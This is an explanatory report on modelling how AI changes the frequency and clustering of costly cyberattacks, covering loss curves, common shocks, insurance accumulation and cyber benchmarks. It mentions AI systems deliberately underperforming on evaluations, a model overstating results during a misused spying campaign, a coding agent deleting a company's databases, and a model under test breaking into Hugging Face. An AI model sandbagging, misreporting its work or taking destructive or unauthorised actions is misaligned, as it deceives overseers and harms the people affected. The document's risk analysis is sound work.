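
In the appendix to their 1981 paper, Kaplan and Garrick build a family of curves by adding up the scenarios' frequencies, with one formula for independent scenarios and another for dependent ones. The second formula needs a joint distribution, which specifies how likely each combination of frequencies is. Few experts could supply one directly, so a shared cause is usually easier to work with.

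The benchmark scores behind AI risk models may understate what an AI system can do, because the testers made too little effort or because the system deliberately performed badly. This error could affect every risk model at once. Murray and colleagues expect its probability to influence the results of larger risk models more than any other input. The two-loop method draws a "yes" or "no" for the error at the start of each pass, and a "yes" raises k in every scenario.

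All of this concerns what analysts don't know about attack rates, and it doesn't mean that attacks happen at the same time. If the severe view is right, power and water are both attacked more often, but the attacks may still occur independently.

### When the model itself may be wrong

The outer loop can draw different models as well as different parameter values. Suppose baseline losses follow the upper half of a log-normal distribution with a median of $10 million. With two events a year, its spread can be set so that losses above $100 million are as frequent as on the Pareto curve. Losses above $1 billion then happen about once in 29,000 years instead of once in 500.

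Pouillot and colleagues handle such choices with a probability tree. In their example, microbiologists are 75% sure that one distribution describes the bacteria and 25% sure that another does, so each pass picks one of the two with those probabilities and then draws a value from it.

The same method works for competing models of how AI changes attacks. Multiplying the whole curve by k assumes that AI increases the frequency of large and small attacks by the same factor. Suppose the analysts give a 25% weight to a model in which AI adds only small attacks, so that the frequency at $1 billion stays at 0.002, and divide the other 75% among the three views in their original proportions. The mean falls from 0.035 to 0.027. The median falls from 0.006 to 0.002, because more than half of the weight is now on the lowest value.

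Experts disagree about whether to weight models in this way. The National Research Council notes that one of its committees preferred to run each model separately and compare the results (sensitivity analysis), but that other scientists disagreed. Weights are hard to justify when analysts can't tell from the records which model is better, but without weights they can't calculate a mean curve or report a probability. An analyst can weight the models and still let readers compare them by publishing the weighted family and marking which model each curve comes from. Readers who reject a model can then drop its curves and rescale the remaining weights.

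Weighting several models doesn't account for anything they all leave out. Networks like SaferAI's can include a "leak" term, a small probability that an attack succeeds by a route that isn't in the model. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity but acknowledge that their models don't cover every route. In the illustration, a 1% leak would raise the chance of success from 5% to 5.95%, and the event rate from 2 to 2.4 a year. The size of the leak is unknown, so it belongs in the outer loop too.

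### What one model's release adds

An AI company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the release would add to the risk. The relevant comparison for this marginal risk is a world in which attackers already have every other available model, not the baseline without AI.

The analyst can use paired draws to calculate how much a release adds to the frequency of harm. In each outer pass, the analyst draws one set of values for the unknowns and uses it to calculate two curves, one with the release and one without it, so the curves differ only in the release's effects. Subtracting the curve without the release from the curve with it gives the added frequency for that pass. Repeating this over many passes gives a distribution of added frequencies.

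Suppose, again as an illustration, that the release would make successful attacks 10% more frequent on every view of AI.

| Losses above $1 billion (illustration) | Without the release | With the release | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No net effect | 0.002 per year | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |
| Moderate | 0.006 | 0.0066 | 0.0006 |
| Severe | 0.16 | 0.176 | 0.016 |
| Mean | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.0035 |

If a program draws separately for the two worlds, it might compare the severe view without the release to the moderate view with it. The release would appear to reduce the risk in 32% of comparisons, although it raises the risk on every view. Separate draws would eventually give the right average, but estimating the added frequency to within about 10% takes roughly 70,000 passes, compared with roughly 300 for paired draws.

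If the inner loop simulates years, both worlds should also use the same random numbers, so that an unlucky run of attacks affects both. Simulation software usually makes this easy. Oracle's *Generating 2D Simulation Results* tells users to fix the sequence of random numbers and its starting point to make simulations comparable.

Paired draws remove sampling noise, but they can't correct a wrong assumption about the release. The severe view might be right because equally capable models are already free to download, in which case one more release would add almost nothing under that view. If it added nothing under the severe view and 10% under the other two, the mean addition would be 0.0003 per year, about a tenth of the figure in the table. The effect of the release is therefore another unknown input that depends on the view of AI, and the analyst should draw the two together.

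### Which results to report

A report needs enough of the family for readers to see the disagreement as well as the average.

| Result to report | In the illustration, for losses above $1 billion |
|---|---|
| The family, with weights | 0.002 per year (40%), 0.006 (40%), 0.16 (20%) |
| The mean curve | 0.035 per year |
| The probability that the frequency exceeds a stated level | 20% for once a century, 60% for once in 200 years |
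| The inputs that drive the spread | k and s on the severe view |

The probability of exceeding a stated frequency is useful to someone enforcing a limit. If a regulator allowed such losses no more than once a century, the mean curve would show only that the average frequency is over the limit. The family of curves shows an 80% chance that the true frequency is within the limit and a 20% chance that it is 16 times the limit.

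With hundreds of curves, a graph can show a band of percentiles or the individual lines, which is called a spaghetti plot. Pouillot and colleagues' software draws both. Bands are easier to read, but when curves cross, as they do if α varies, a percentile line may not match the curve from any single set of inputs. Plotting a few dozen individual lines behind the band lets readers see curves that do.

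The EPA also asks analysts to state which inputs represent chance and which represent lack of knowledge, to discuss any dependence between them, and to give enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation. It recommends including an ordinary single estimate and showing where that estimate falls in the distribution. In the illustration, using the moderate view alone would give 0.006, which is the median but only a sixth of the mean.

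To find which inputs drive the spread, Pouillot and colleagues rank them by how strongly each one correlates with the result. That works poorly when the inputs are correlated with each other. In the illustration, s is 4 only when k is 10, so a ranking can't show which matters more. Fixing one input at a time is more informative. The mean frequency at $1 billion would fall from 0.035 to 0.007 if the analysts learned that AI had no effect on severity (s = 1), and to 0.005 if they learned that it had no effect on the number of successful attacks (k = 1). Most of the mean comes from the two effects happening together, so good evidence against either one would remove most of it.

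## What changes when many incidents depend on one AI model?

The Poisson formula assumes that attacks are independent of each other once the rate is known. This assumption is hard to defend if attackers, or the companies they attack, all use the same few AI models. A model can then act as a common shock, which is a single cause that raises many losses at the same time. This can happen through shared capability, where a model learns to find flaws in remote-access software and every group that uses it can start breaking into utilities in the same month. It can also happen through shared dependence, where thousands of companies rely on one model and all suffer losses when it fails or somebody tampers with it.

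Shared ignorance is a different problem. In the four power, fuel and water scenarios, analysts rely on the same uncertain estimate of uplift, so an error in it can make them wrong about all four, even if the attacks are independent.

### A year with 550 incidents

The running illustration has only two events a year, too few to show clustering. This example, also invented, has many incidents, each costing exactly $10 million. In the independent case, the rate is 100 incidents a year. In the clustered case, the rate is 50 in nine years out of ten and 550 in the other one, when attackers gain a new way into equipment that hundreds of companies use.

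| (Illustration, $10 million per incident) | Independent | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Mean annual loss | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Standard deviation | $100 million | $1.5 billion |
| Typical year | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Chance of a year above $3 billion | Practically nil | 10% |
| Largest single loss | $10 million | $10 million |

The means are equal because 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 550 = 100. In most years the clustered case looks safer. An analyst with only five years of data has a 59% chance of seeing no bad year, and would then estimate the mean loss at half its true value.

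The standard deviations come from the variance of a Poisson count N whose rate Λ is itself random:

Var(N) = E[Λ] + Var(Λ).

E[Λ] is the variance of a Poisson count around its rate, averaged over the possible rates. Var(Λ) is the variance of the rate itself. In the clustered case, E[Λ] is 100 and Var(Λ) is 0.9 × 50² + 0.1 × 450² = 22,500. The total variance is 22,600, almost all of it from variation in the rate, so the standard deviation is about 150 incidents, or $1.5 billion.

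If the loss per incident, Y, also varies, the variance of the year's total is E[Λ] × E[Y²] + Var(Λ) × E[Y]². This follows from the general formula for a total claim amount in Awiszus and colleagues. In the running illustration this variance is infinite, because losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, and E[Y²] is infinite for any Pareto with α of 2 or less, so the analyst has to simulate years and compare the chances of exceeding particular totals.

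Clustering also keeps insurers from reducing risk by covering more companies, which is their main way of doing so. With ten times as many companies, independent incidents average 1,000 a year, and the standard deviation falls from 10% of the mean to about 3%. When incidents cluster, the rates become 500 and 5,500, and the standard deviation stays at 150% of the mean.

Shared ignorance can give next year's total exactly the same distribution as in the clustered case. Suppose the rate never changes, but analysts give a 90% probability to 50 incidents a year and a 10% probability to 550. As in the earlier ten-year calculations, the decade's total has a different distribution. Its standard deviation is $15 billion with this fixed but unknown rate, around a mean of $10 billion, compared with $4.8 billion if bad years come by chance. One year with 50 incidents would also make analysts almost certain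 of a fixed rate, whereas a quiet year in the clustered case gives no information about the next. Shared ignorance therefore belongs in the spread between the curves of a family, while shared capability and shared dependence belong inside each curve.

### One event or 500?

No incident in either case costs more than $10 million, so the occurrence curve and F(x) do not show the risk of a very costly year. Only the aggregate curve, which uses the year's total cost, shows that risk.

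The other remedy is to count the cluster as one event. A bad year then has 50 ordinary incidents and one event that costs about $5 billion. This raises F(x) from zero to 0.1 per year at every loss size between $10 million and nearly $5 billion, but leaves the mean annual loss at $1 billion.

People who record real events have to make the same choice. Uddagiri reports in *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0* that the UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre classified the 2025 attacks on British retailers, including Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, as a single systemic event that cost £270–440 million. An insurer that recorded each retailer separately would get a different curve from the same facts. Moody's sells a model of such concentrations, but Uddagiri concludes that 2025 had no true systemic event.

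AI makes it easier for one operation to reach many victims. The Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign of 2025, in which AI did most of the tactical work, is an example. Anthropic, which calls the group GTG-1002, reported that it used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Under the illustration's rule, which counts campaigns, that is one operation and not 30. (It wouldn't appear on the illustrative curve at all, because the aim was to steal information and not to disrupt a supply.)

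The harder problem for a frequency model is that the 30 attempts shared a tool and its operators. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of six or more successes is 7%. Now suppose the tool works in one campaign out of three, with a 30% chance of success against each target, and always fails in the other two. The expected number of successes is still three, but the chance of six or more rises to 31%, and the chance of none rises from 4% to 67%.

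Incidents that depend on one model are also limited by its weaknesses. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, which hindered the whole operation. Anthropic was describing misuse of its own product, and it published no figure for the victims' losses.

In January and February 2026, a much less skilled criminal used AI to compromise more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in at least 55 countries, according to *Machine State of Mind*, a CyberCube report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum. The attacker needed only exposed login pages and weak passwords, not a new software flaw, and AI made it possible to attack so many firewalls.

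### Random rates and common shocks

Awiszus and colleagues classify cyber risks by what connects them. Idiosyncratic risks, such as an employee's mistake, affect one company at a time. Systematic risks come from something companies have in common, such as a piece of software. Systemic risks spread from company to company, as a worm does, or arise when attackers and defenders react to each other. Under this scheme, shared capability and shared dependence are mostly systematic risks.

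The usual model for systematic risk is a Cox process, a Poisson process with a random rate. Awiszus and colleagues suggest letting the rate depend on factors such as the discovery of flaws in common software, improvements in security and progress in attack tools. In the model, incidents are independent once those factors are known. The clustered case above is a simple version in which the rate changes once a year and last year's rate has no effect on this year's. In a more realistic version, the rate persists for a while, so months with many attacks tend to follow one another.

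Fitting a Cox process requires a long series of dated incidents, and preferably a record of the factors that affect their rate. Awiszus and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet that found correlation between the numbers of attacks at different times, which is evidence against a Poisson process with independent counts. But Awiszus and colleagues think it will be difficult to specify a random rate that reproduces the observed pattern.

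A common-shock model is more specific because it represents the cause directly. Suppose 1,000 companies use one AI provider. Once in ten years, a fault reaches the provider's customers, and each then has a 50% chance of losing $10 million. This produces the 500 extra incidents in the illustration. Each company has a 5% chance of such a loss in a given year. If the companies' losses were independent, the chance that any given pair would both suffer a loss in the same year would be 0.25%. With the common shock, it is 2.5%, ten times higher. Neither company could discover this from its own records.

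To use this model, the analyst needs to know who uses which provider, how often faults occur, and what share of a provider's customers each fault affects. Insurers can ask their policyholders which provider they use. The analyst largely has to guess the other two for AI providers, because they have had large numbers of business customers for only a few years.

*A Bivariate Compound Dynamic Contagion Process for Cyber Insurance* (Jang and Oh, 2020) combines common shocks with contagion. An outside shock raises the rates of two kinds of loss at once, by amounts that may be related, and both rates then decay. Each loss also temporarily raises the rate of further losses of its own kind. This model suits shared capability quite well, because a new attack tool makes losses more likely for a while rather than causing them all on one day. Jang and Oh use numerical examples to show how to calculate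 insurance premiums with the model, but they don't establish how large the shocks are in practice.

### Attacks that lead to more attacks

The contagion in that model is a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The rate at time t is

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ φ(t − Tₙ),

where λ₀ is the background rate, the Tₙ are the times of past attacks, and φ describes how much an attack adds and how quickly its effect fades. The area under φ is the average number of further attacks that one attack directly triggers. Call it b. Those attacks trigger others, so each background attack leads on average to 1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b) attacks in total, including itself. That is two attacks if b = 0.5 and ten if b = 0.9. If b is above 1, the expected number grows without limit.

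If the chains of attacks finish within the year, the variance of the annual count is roughly the mean divided by (1 − b)². With the illustration's 100 incidents a year, the standard deviation is $200 million when b = 0.5 and $1 billion when b = 0.9. Matching the clustered case's $1.5 billion would require a b of about 0.93. When b is near 1, even a small error in it changes the standard deviation a lot.

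A standard Hawkes process is likely to produce such an error, because contagion is the only way it can account for a cluster. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, added newly published software flaws as outside shocks that also raise the rate of attacks. They took the attacks from Hackmageddon, a public database, and tried three lists of flaws: those exploited in the Hackmageddon attacks, a catalogue of all flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and the much larger US National Vulnerability Database. Refining the choice of list nearly halved the estimate of b, because much of what had looked like contagion was a response to the same flaws.

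They also tested the idea on simulated attacks with a known b of 0.71. The model with outside shocks estimated 0.69, but the standard model estimated 1.04, which would mean that attacks multiply without end. The test used a single simulated three-day record with deliberately strong outside shocks, so it shows that the error can happen but is weak evidence of how large the error usually is.

The distinction matters to defenders because stopping an early attack prevents several more if attacks trigger each other, but achieves little if they all exploit one flaw, which has to be fixed instead. The release of a more capable AI model could look like contagion in a list of attacks, because many groups would become more active at about the same time. An analyst could treat release dates as outside shocks, as Boumezoued and colleagues did with flaws, but the estimate would be rougher because there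 are far fewer major releases than flaws.

Boumezoued and colleagues then add a second phase for the response. At a chosen time, new flaws stop adding to the rate, the background rate and the effect of past attacks both fall, and later attacks become less contagious. They estimated the first phase from data but compared scenarios for the second, because responses differ so much between organisations.

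### Copulas and the worst years

Copulas, used in the previous section to link uncertain inputs, can also link losses. The analyst first estimates the distribution of annual losses for each sector separately, then chooses a copula to describe how strongly the sectors' bad years coincide. This is convenient because the analyst doesn't need to know why they coincide, but copulas that give similar results for ordinary years can give different results for the worst ones.

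Suppose that, for any two years, the year with higher losses for power companies has a 75% chance of also having higher losses for water companies. Two common copulas, the Gaussian and the Gumbel, can both match this figure. The table gives the chance that water companies have an extremely bad year when power companies do.

| (Illustration) | 1-in-100 year for both | 1-in-1,000 year for both |
|---|---|---|
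| Independent losses | 1% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian copula | 27% | 17% |
| Gumbel copula | 59% | 59% |

The link between sectors' losses weakens as the years get worse under the Gaussian copula, but not under the Gumbel copula. To tell the two apart, an analyst would need many years in which at least one sector had extreme losses, but cyber insurance has existed for only a few decades.

The link between the frequency and severity of hacking breaches, mentioned earlier, comes from a 2020 study by Sun, Xu and Zhao that used a Gumbel copula. The study doesn't establish that two companies, or two sectors, have their worst years at the same time.

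When the shared provider is known, a common-shock model seems better than a copula. Analysts can use it to model what happens if half of the customers switch to another provider, whereas they would have to re-estimate a copula from losses that haven't happened yet.

### Who depends on which model

CyberCube's *Rise of AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* (April 2026) warned that dependence on a few computing, cloud and model providers creates shared points of failure, and called on modellers to start including them. How urgent this is depends on whether AI continues to assist people's work or becomes part of core operations. Artemis' *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses. Introduces aggregation, correlation risks*, which covers the same briefing, also lists chip-making equipment and chip fabrication as bottlenecks. It cautions that nobody can yet be certain that AI has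 added to insurers' losses.

For now, dependence on the cloud is probably a larger concern than dependence on one AI model. Intelligent Insurer's *Cloud risk still outweighs AI as a systemic cyber threat, says CyberCube* (June 2026) reported that cloud dependence was the more immediate systemic threat. In October 2025, a software fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted thousands of companies for about 15 hours, without any attacker. The two dependencies overlap because many companies reach their AI models through a cloud provider.

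In *Machine State of Mind*, which CyberCube published in September, Laux and colleagues sort AI losses into six families of events. One covers failures in the AI supply chain: a poisoned or compromised model, a flaw in a widely used connector, an outage, or the withdrawal of a model. They consider these among the most systemic AI risks because one event could affect all of a model's users at once. They put the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where the attacker was an OpenAI model under test, in a separate family for bad decisions by AI. Their framework identifies the shocks that a risk model would need to include, but it gives no event rates or modelled losses.

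The list of exposed companies is hard to compile. An outside scan can establish that a company uses Claude, but it can't easily determine what for. Companies can describe their use in a questionnaire, but their answers may soon be out of date. This is a serious gap for a common-shock model because losses depend on how each company uses Claude. An outage that stops a marketing team's chatbot costs almost nothing, while the same outage could halt a company that uses Claude to process every order.

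Their example of a withdrawal is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was available for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced it offline. *Your AI provider just became a single point of failure* (Christner, 2026) dates the government's order to 12 June, and Laux and colleagues date the model's return to 1 July, so users were without it for nearly three weeks. This shows that a model can become unavailable to everyone at once for reasons unrelated to attacks or faults. It is a poor basis for estimating the losses from a withdrawal, because hardly any company can have come to depend on the model in three days.

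If companies did depend on a model, and losing its provider for one day cost them 1% of a year's revenue, as the CyberCube and Munich Re survey suggested for cloud providers, 500 companies with revenues of $1 billion each would lose $10 million each. The total would be $5 billion, which happens to match the size of the cluster in the illustration. This is a rough upper estimate, because most companies could probably manage a day without their AI provider at much lower cost.

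### What insurers do about accumulation

Insurers use "accumulation" to mean a build-up of policies that one event could trigger. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but can't price a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives Aon's figure as 10,000 claims. Whether insurers could absorb that many claims depends on the size of each one. At $40,000 each, they would total $400 million, but at $1 million each they would total $10 billion, about two thirds of the nearly $15 billion that all customers paid in cyber insurance premiums in 2025.

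Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US market, issued three optional exclusions for general liability policies, listed in National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for advertising and personal injury, and CG 35 08 concerns liability for products and completed work. AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American have also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet.

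Cyber insurers have mostly gone the other way and now state in writing that they cover security failures caused by AI, though the cover can be small. Infosecurity Magazine describes policies with a $5 million limit that would pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. It also says that some insurers exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers, an exclusion aimed directly at common shocks. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* finds that some British insurers are writing AI into their main commercial policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

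Most policies do neither. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND read insurers' regulatory filings and found that most of the market had not stated a position on AI losses. Silence is the hardest case to model, because an insurer can't add up its exposure to a model failure without knowing which of its policies would pay.

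The insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM published four loss scenarios in September 2026: a payment fraud with deepfakes, a data breach, a defective AI output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that their report doesn't match the scenarios to types of cover. Only the outage is inherently a common shock. A defective output is a common shock if the defect lies in the model, but an isolated loss if it comes from how one company set the model up. When a coding agent deleted the databases of the company PocketOS in April 2026, part of the cause was an access token with too many permissions, a problem that other customers of the same AI provider wouldn't necessarily have.

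Exclusions remove a cluster of losses from an insurer's aggregate curve, but the losses still fall on the affected companies, and possibly on governments. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports that the reinsurer and the London School of Economics argued in September 2026 that extreme cyber accumulation exceeds what private insurers can carry. If exclusions spread, claims records will also contain fewer of the losses that an analyst most needs to estimate the size of a shock.

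### Is it safer to have several providers?

Spreading customers over several providers makes very large losses rarer if the providers fail independently. The table shows the illustration's customers divided among five providers, each with the same annual chance of failure as the single provider.

| (Illustration) | One provider | Five providers |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of $10 million from one failure | 500 | 100 |
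| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 10% | 41% |
| Mean annual loss, with 50 ordinary incidents | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Standard deviation | $1.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Chance of a year above $3 billion | 10% | 0.9% |

A single provider might fail less often, because it can afford better security and can repair a fault for everyone at once. If it failed once in 50 years instead of once in ten, the mean annual loss would fall to $600 million. But the chance of a year above $3 billion would be 2%, more than twice the chance with five providers. To match that lower chance, the single provider would have to be nearly 12 times as reliable as each of the five. A reasonable person could prefer one provider to reduce average losses, or five to make a ruinous year less likely.

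The figures for five providers are optimistic, because real providers share suppliers. In CyberCube's map of the AI supply chain, one company dominates the market for AI chips and another makes most of the advanced ones. Two AI companies may also rent computers from the same cloud provider, whose failure would stop both.

The argument for concentration is stronger for misuse, because a provider that runs its own model can see how people use it and cut off attackers everywhere at once. Anthropic says it detected the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days banning accounts, notifying victims and working with the authorities. It also held back Claude Mythos in April 2026 so that software companies could fix flaws before attackers had similar help. The companies could not have had that head start if several developers had released equally capable models in the same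 week.

How quickly the provider stops the misuse makes a large difference. Suppose the 500 extra incidents in the illustration's bad year come from misuse of one model and would be spread evenly over the year. If the provider stops the misuse after ten days, about 14 of them happen, and the year's total is about $640 million instead of $5.5 billion. If the provider takes three months, 125 happen.

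This assumes that attackers can't switch to another model. If half of the remaining attacks continue with another model, the total is about $3.1 billion even with a ten-day response. If anyone can download the model, its developer can't see who is misusing it or withdraw the copies that attackers already have.

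## How can the curves be tested, and how soon do they go out of date?

A billion-dollar attack on power, fuel or water may not happen for decades, even if AI has made one much more likely, so an analyst who waits for one will learn very little about whether a curve is right. But each curve in the family also predicts how often smaller losses happen, and a year or two of records can test those predictions. The harder problem is that AI may have changed by the time the results are in.

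### What a quiet year rules out

The three views of AI in the running illustration predict about 0.063, 0.19 and 5.1 losses a year above $100 million. If a year passes without such a loss, the Poisson formula gives the probability of that under each view, and Bayes' theorem uses those probabilities to update the weight on each view.

| View of AI (illustration) | Weight before | Chance of a quiet year | Product | Weight after |
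|---|---|---|---|---|
| No net effect | 0.4 | 0.939 | 0.375 | 0.53 |
| Moderate | 0.4 | 0.827 | 0.331 | 0.47 |
| Severe | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The severe view accounted for most of the mean frequency at $1 billion, so the mean falls from 0.035 to about 0.004 per year, or from once in 28 years to once in about 240. A single loss above $100 million would also lower the severe view's weight, to 7%, because that view predicts five such losses. Two losses would raise the view's weight to 71%.

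Testing against billion-dollar losses alone would be much slower. A year without one lowers the weight of the severe view only from 20% to 18%. With α = 1.5, losses above $1 billion are 32 times rarer than losses above $100 million, so 32 years without a billion-dollar loss provide as much evidence against the severe view as one year without a $100 million loss. For losses above $10 billion, the equivalent period is 1,000 years.

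The quiet year hardly helps to choose between the "no net effect" and "moderate" views, because both predict no $100 million loss in most years. Smaller losses distinguish them better, because "no net effect" predicts two attacks a year above $10 million and "moderate" predicts six. A year with exactly two would make "no net effect" about six times as likely as "moderate". It would take 14 years without a $100 million loss to reach the same odds.

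The new mean at $1 billion still depends on the assumed tail, which is the same in all three views. With α = 1.5, about 3% of losses above $100 million also exceed $1 billion. If α were 0.65 above $100 million, that share would be 22%, and the mean after the quiet year would be 0.029 instead of 0.004. A year with no losses above $100 million provides no evidence about which α is right.

The quiet year would also be weak evidence against uplift that affects only the largest attacks. Suppose the severe view were instead that AI adds billion-dollar attacks at a rate of 0.16 a year and has no other effect. Under that view, the expected number of losses above $100 million would be only 0.22 a year, and a quiet year would leave the view's weight at 18.5%. Moderate losses are a good test of how often attacks succeed, but they provide little evidence about whether AI has made a new kind of disaster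 possible.

### When the rate changes during the year

All of this assumes that each view's rate stays fixed. If new models keep raising k, the event rate is a function of time, λ(t), and the expected number of losses above x between dates a and b is

∫ₐᵇ λ(t) S(x, t) dt,

where S(x, t) is the share of events at time t that cost more than x. Call this number N. The chance of at least one such loss is 1 − exp(−N), if the losses are independent once the rate is known.

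Suppose AI has no net effect for eleven months, and on 1 December a new model makes the severe view true. The expected number of losses above $100 million that year is 11/12 × 0.063 + 1/12 × 5.1 = 0.48, so there is still a 62% chance of no such loss. A year without one is therefore strong evidence that the severe view was not true throughout the year, but very weak evidence that it is not true now.

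The same applies to models that don't exist yet. If there is a 15% chance that a new model makes the severe view true at the start of next year, the mean frequency at $1 billion for that year is 0.85 × 0.004 + 0.15 × 0.16, or about 0.027, most of the way back to 0.035. The 15% has to come from a forecast of AI progress, because past loss records don't contain it.

More years of data can make the estimate worse. If the event rate doubles every year, the expected number of events next year is twice last year's rate, but about five times the average rate over the last five years. An analyst who follows the usual advice to use the longest available record would therefore underestimate next year's events by more than one who used only the most recent year.

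A curve needs a label with the date of the estimate, the period it covers, and the AI capability it assumes, including who can use it. An estimate of 0.006 losses a year above $1 billion could be right for 2025 and badly wrong for 2027. A conditional curve describes the risk *if* attackers have AI of a certain level. A forecast averages the conditional curves, weighted by the chance of each level in the period. When a better AI model appears, the forecast goes out of date, but the analyst can update it by keeping the conditional curves and changing their weights.

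Conditional curves last longer, but they also go out of date as the rest of the world changes. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI gives the example of the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data but now increasingly only steals it. SaferAI expects to have to update its models constantly and eventually replace them.

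### How newer models overtook the estimates

SaferAI was right to choose a conditional method, because the AI it called state of the art in late 2025 was soon out of date. On Cybench, the benchmark of hacking-competition tasks, it used a score of 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about 20 of 37 tasks solved. Counting the five untested tasks as failures lowered the score to 48% of 42. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published that April, reports that both Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in a 35-task subset at the first attempt. Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated, meaning it is too easy to measure further progress.

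BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, is harder to update. SaferAI used BountyBench's "Detect" tasks, in which a model has to find a flaw. The best Detect score in *BountyBench* (2025) was 12.5%, with up to three attempts per task, compared with 67.5% for exploiting a known flaw and 90% for patching one. It was still the top Detect score on the leaderboard in December 2025, according to data in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), and newer scores don't seem to be public.

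In SaferAI's models, the factors tied to Cybench should now be set at or near the level for AI that solves the hardest tasks, but there is no current BountyBench score for setting the factors tied to that benchmark. The BountyBench score is probably more important, because the experts' estimates of uplift rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench.

Once several models score 100%, a benchmark can no longer show which of them is more dangerous. *ExploitBench* (May 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. All nine could reach the faulty code in nearly every case. The eight publicly available models almost never went on to obtain the tools needed to break out of the engine's protective sandbox, and GPT-5.5 did so for only one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not public, reached the benchmark's top level on 18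 of the 41 flaws.

Public models may have closed much of that gap within a few months. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) gives reported ExploitBench scores of about 70% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 by August. These are overall capability scores, so they aren't directly comparable with 18 out of 41.

Respondents to GovAI's worm survey had similar trouble predicting dates. Asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits in three months, the median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029. The last answers came in January 2026, when models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative.

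They don't think the condition has been met, because nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of that level, which anyone could download, would meet it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on its cyber tests in 2025, and that the gap has since narrowed. Counting 6 to 10 months from April 2026 gives a date between October 2026 and February 2027, years before either median forecast. This is only a rough guide, because a model can match Mythos on a test without helping a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, and only a study with real people could show whether it does.

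### What the UK's simulated networks show

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack, using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI built it because real attacks chain dozens of steps, which can take human experts hours, days or weeks. Another, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system, so it is closer to the attacks in the running illustration.

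| Model | The Last Ones, completed | Cooling Tower, completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| GPT-5.5, first results | 2 of 10 | None |
| Newer version of Mythos, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The GPT-5.5 results come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which noted that no model had yet completed Cooling Tower. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* soon reported that the newer version had completed every range, including Cooling Tower. The success rates for Mythos are less certain because they come from Tech Jack Solutions, which warned that it could not check them against AISI's page. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 61% (90% interval).

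The ranges omit active defenders and defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The results could therefore greatly overstate the chance of success in a long attack. For illustration, if real defenders had a 5% chance of stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps, only 19% of otherwise successful attacks would get through, and a 60% success rate in the simulation would fall to 12%. A range also provides no evidence about how many groups would attack, how long the power would stay off, or what the outage would cost. It can inform the chance of success, which is one part of k, but not the number of attempts, nor s or α.

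Sceptics have questioned how large the jump in capability was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions their point that GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, which supports this point. These results weaken the case that Mythos was unique, but they don't make the curves last any longer, because two companies' models had reached a level that no model had reached the year before.

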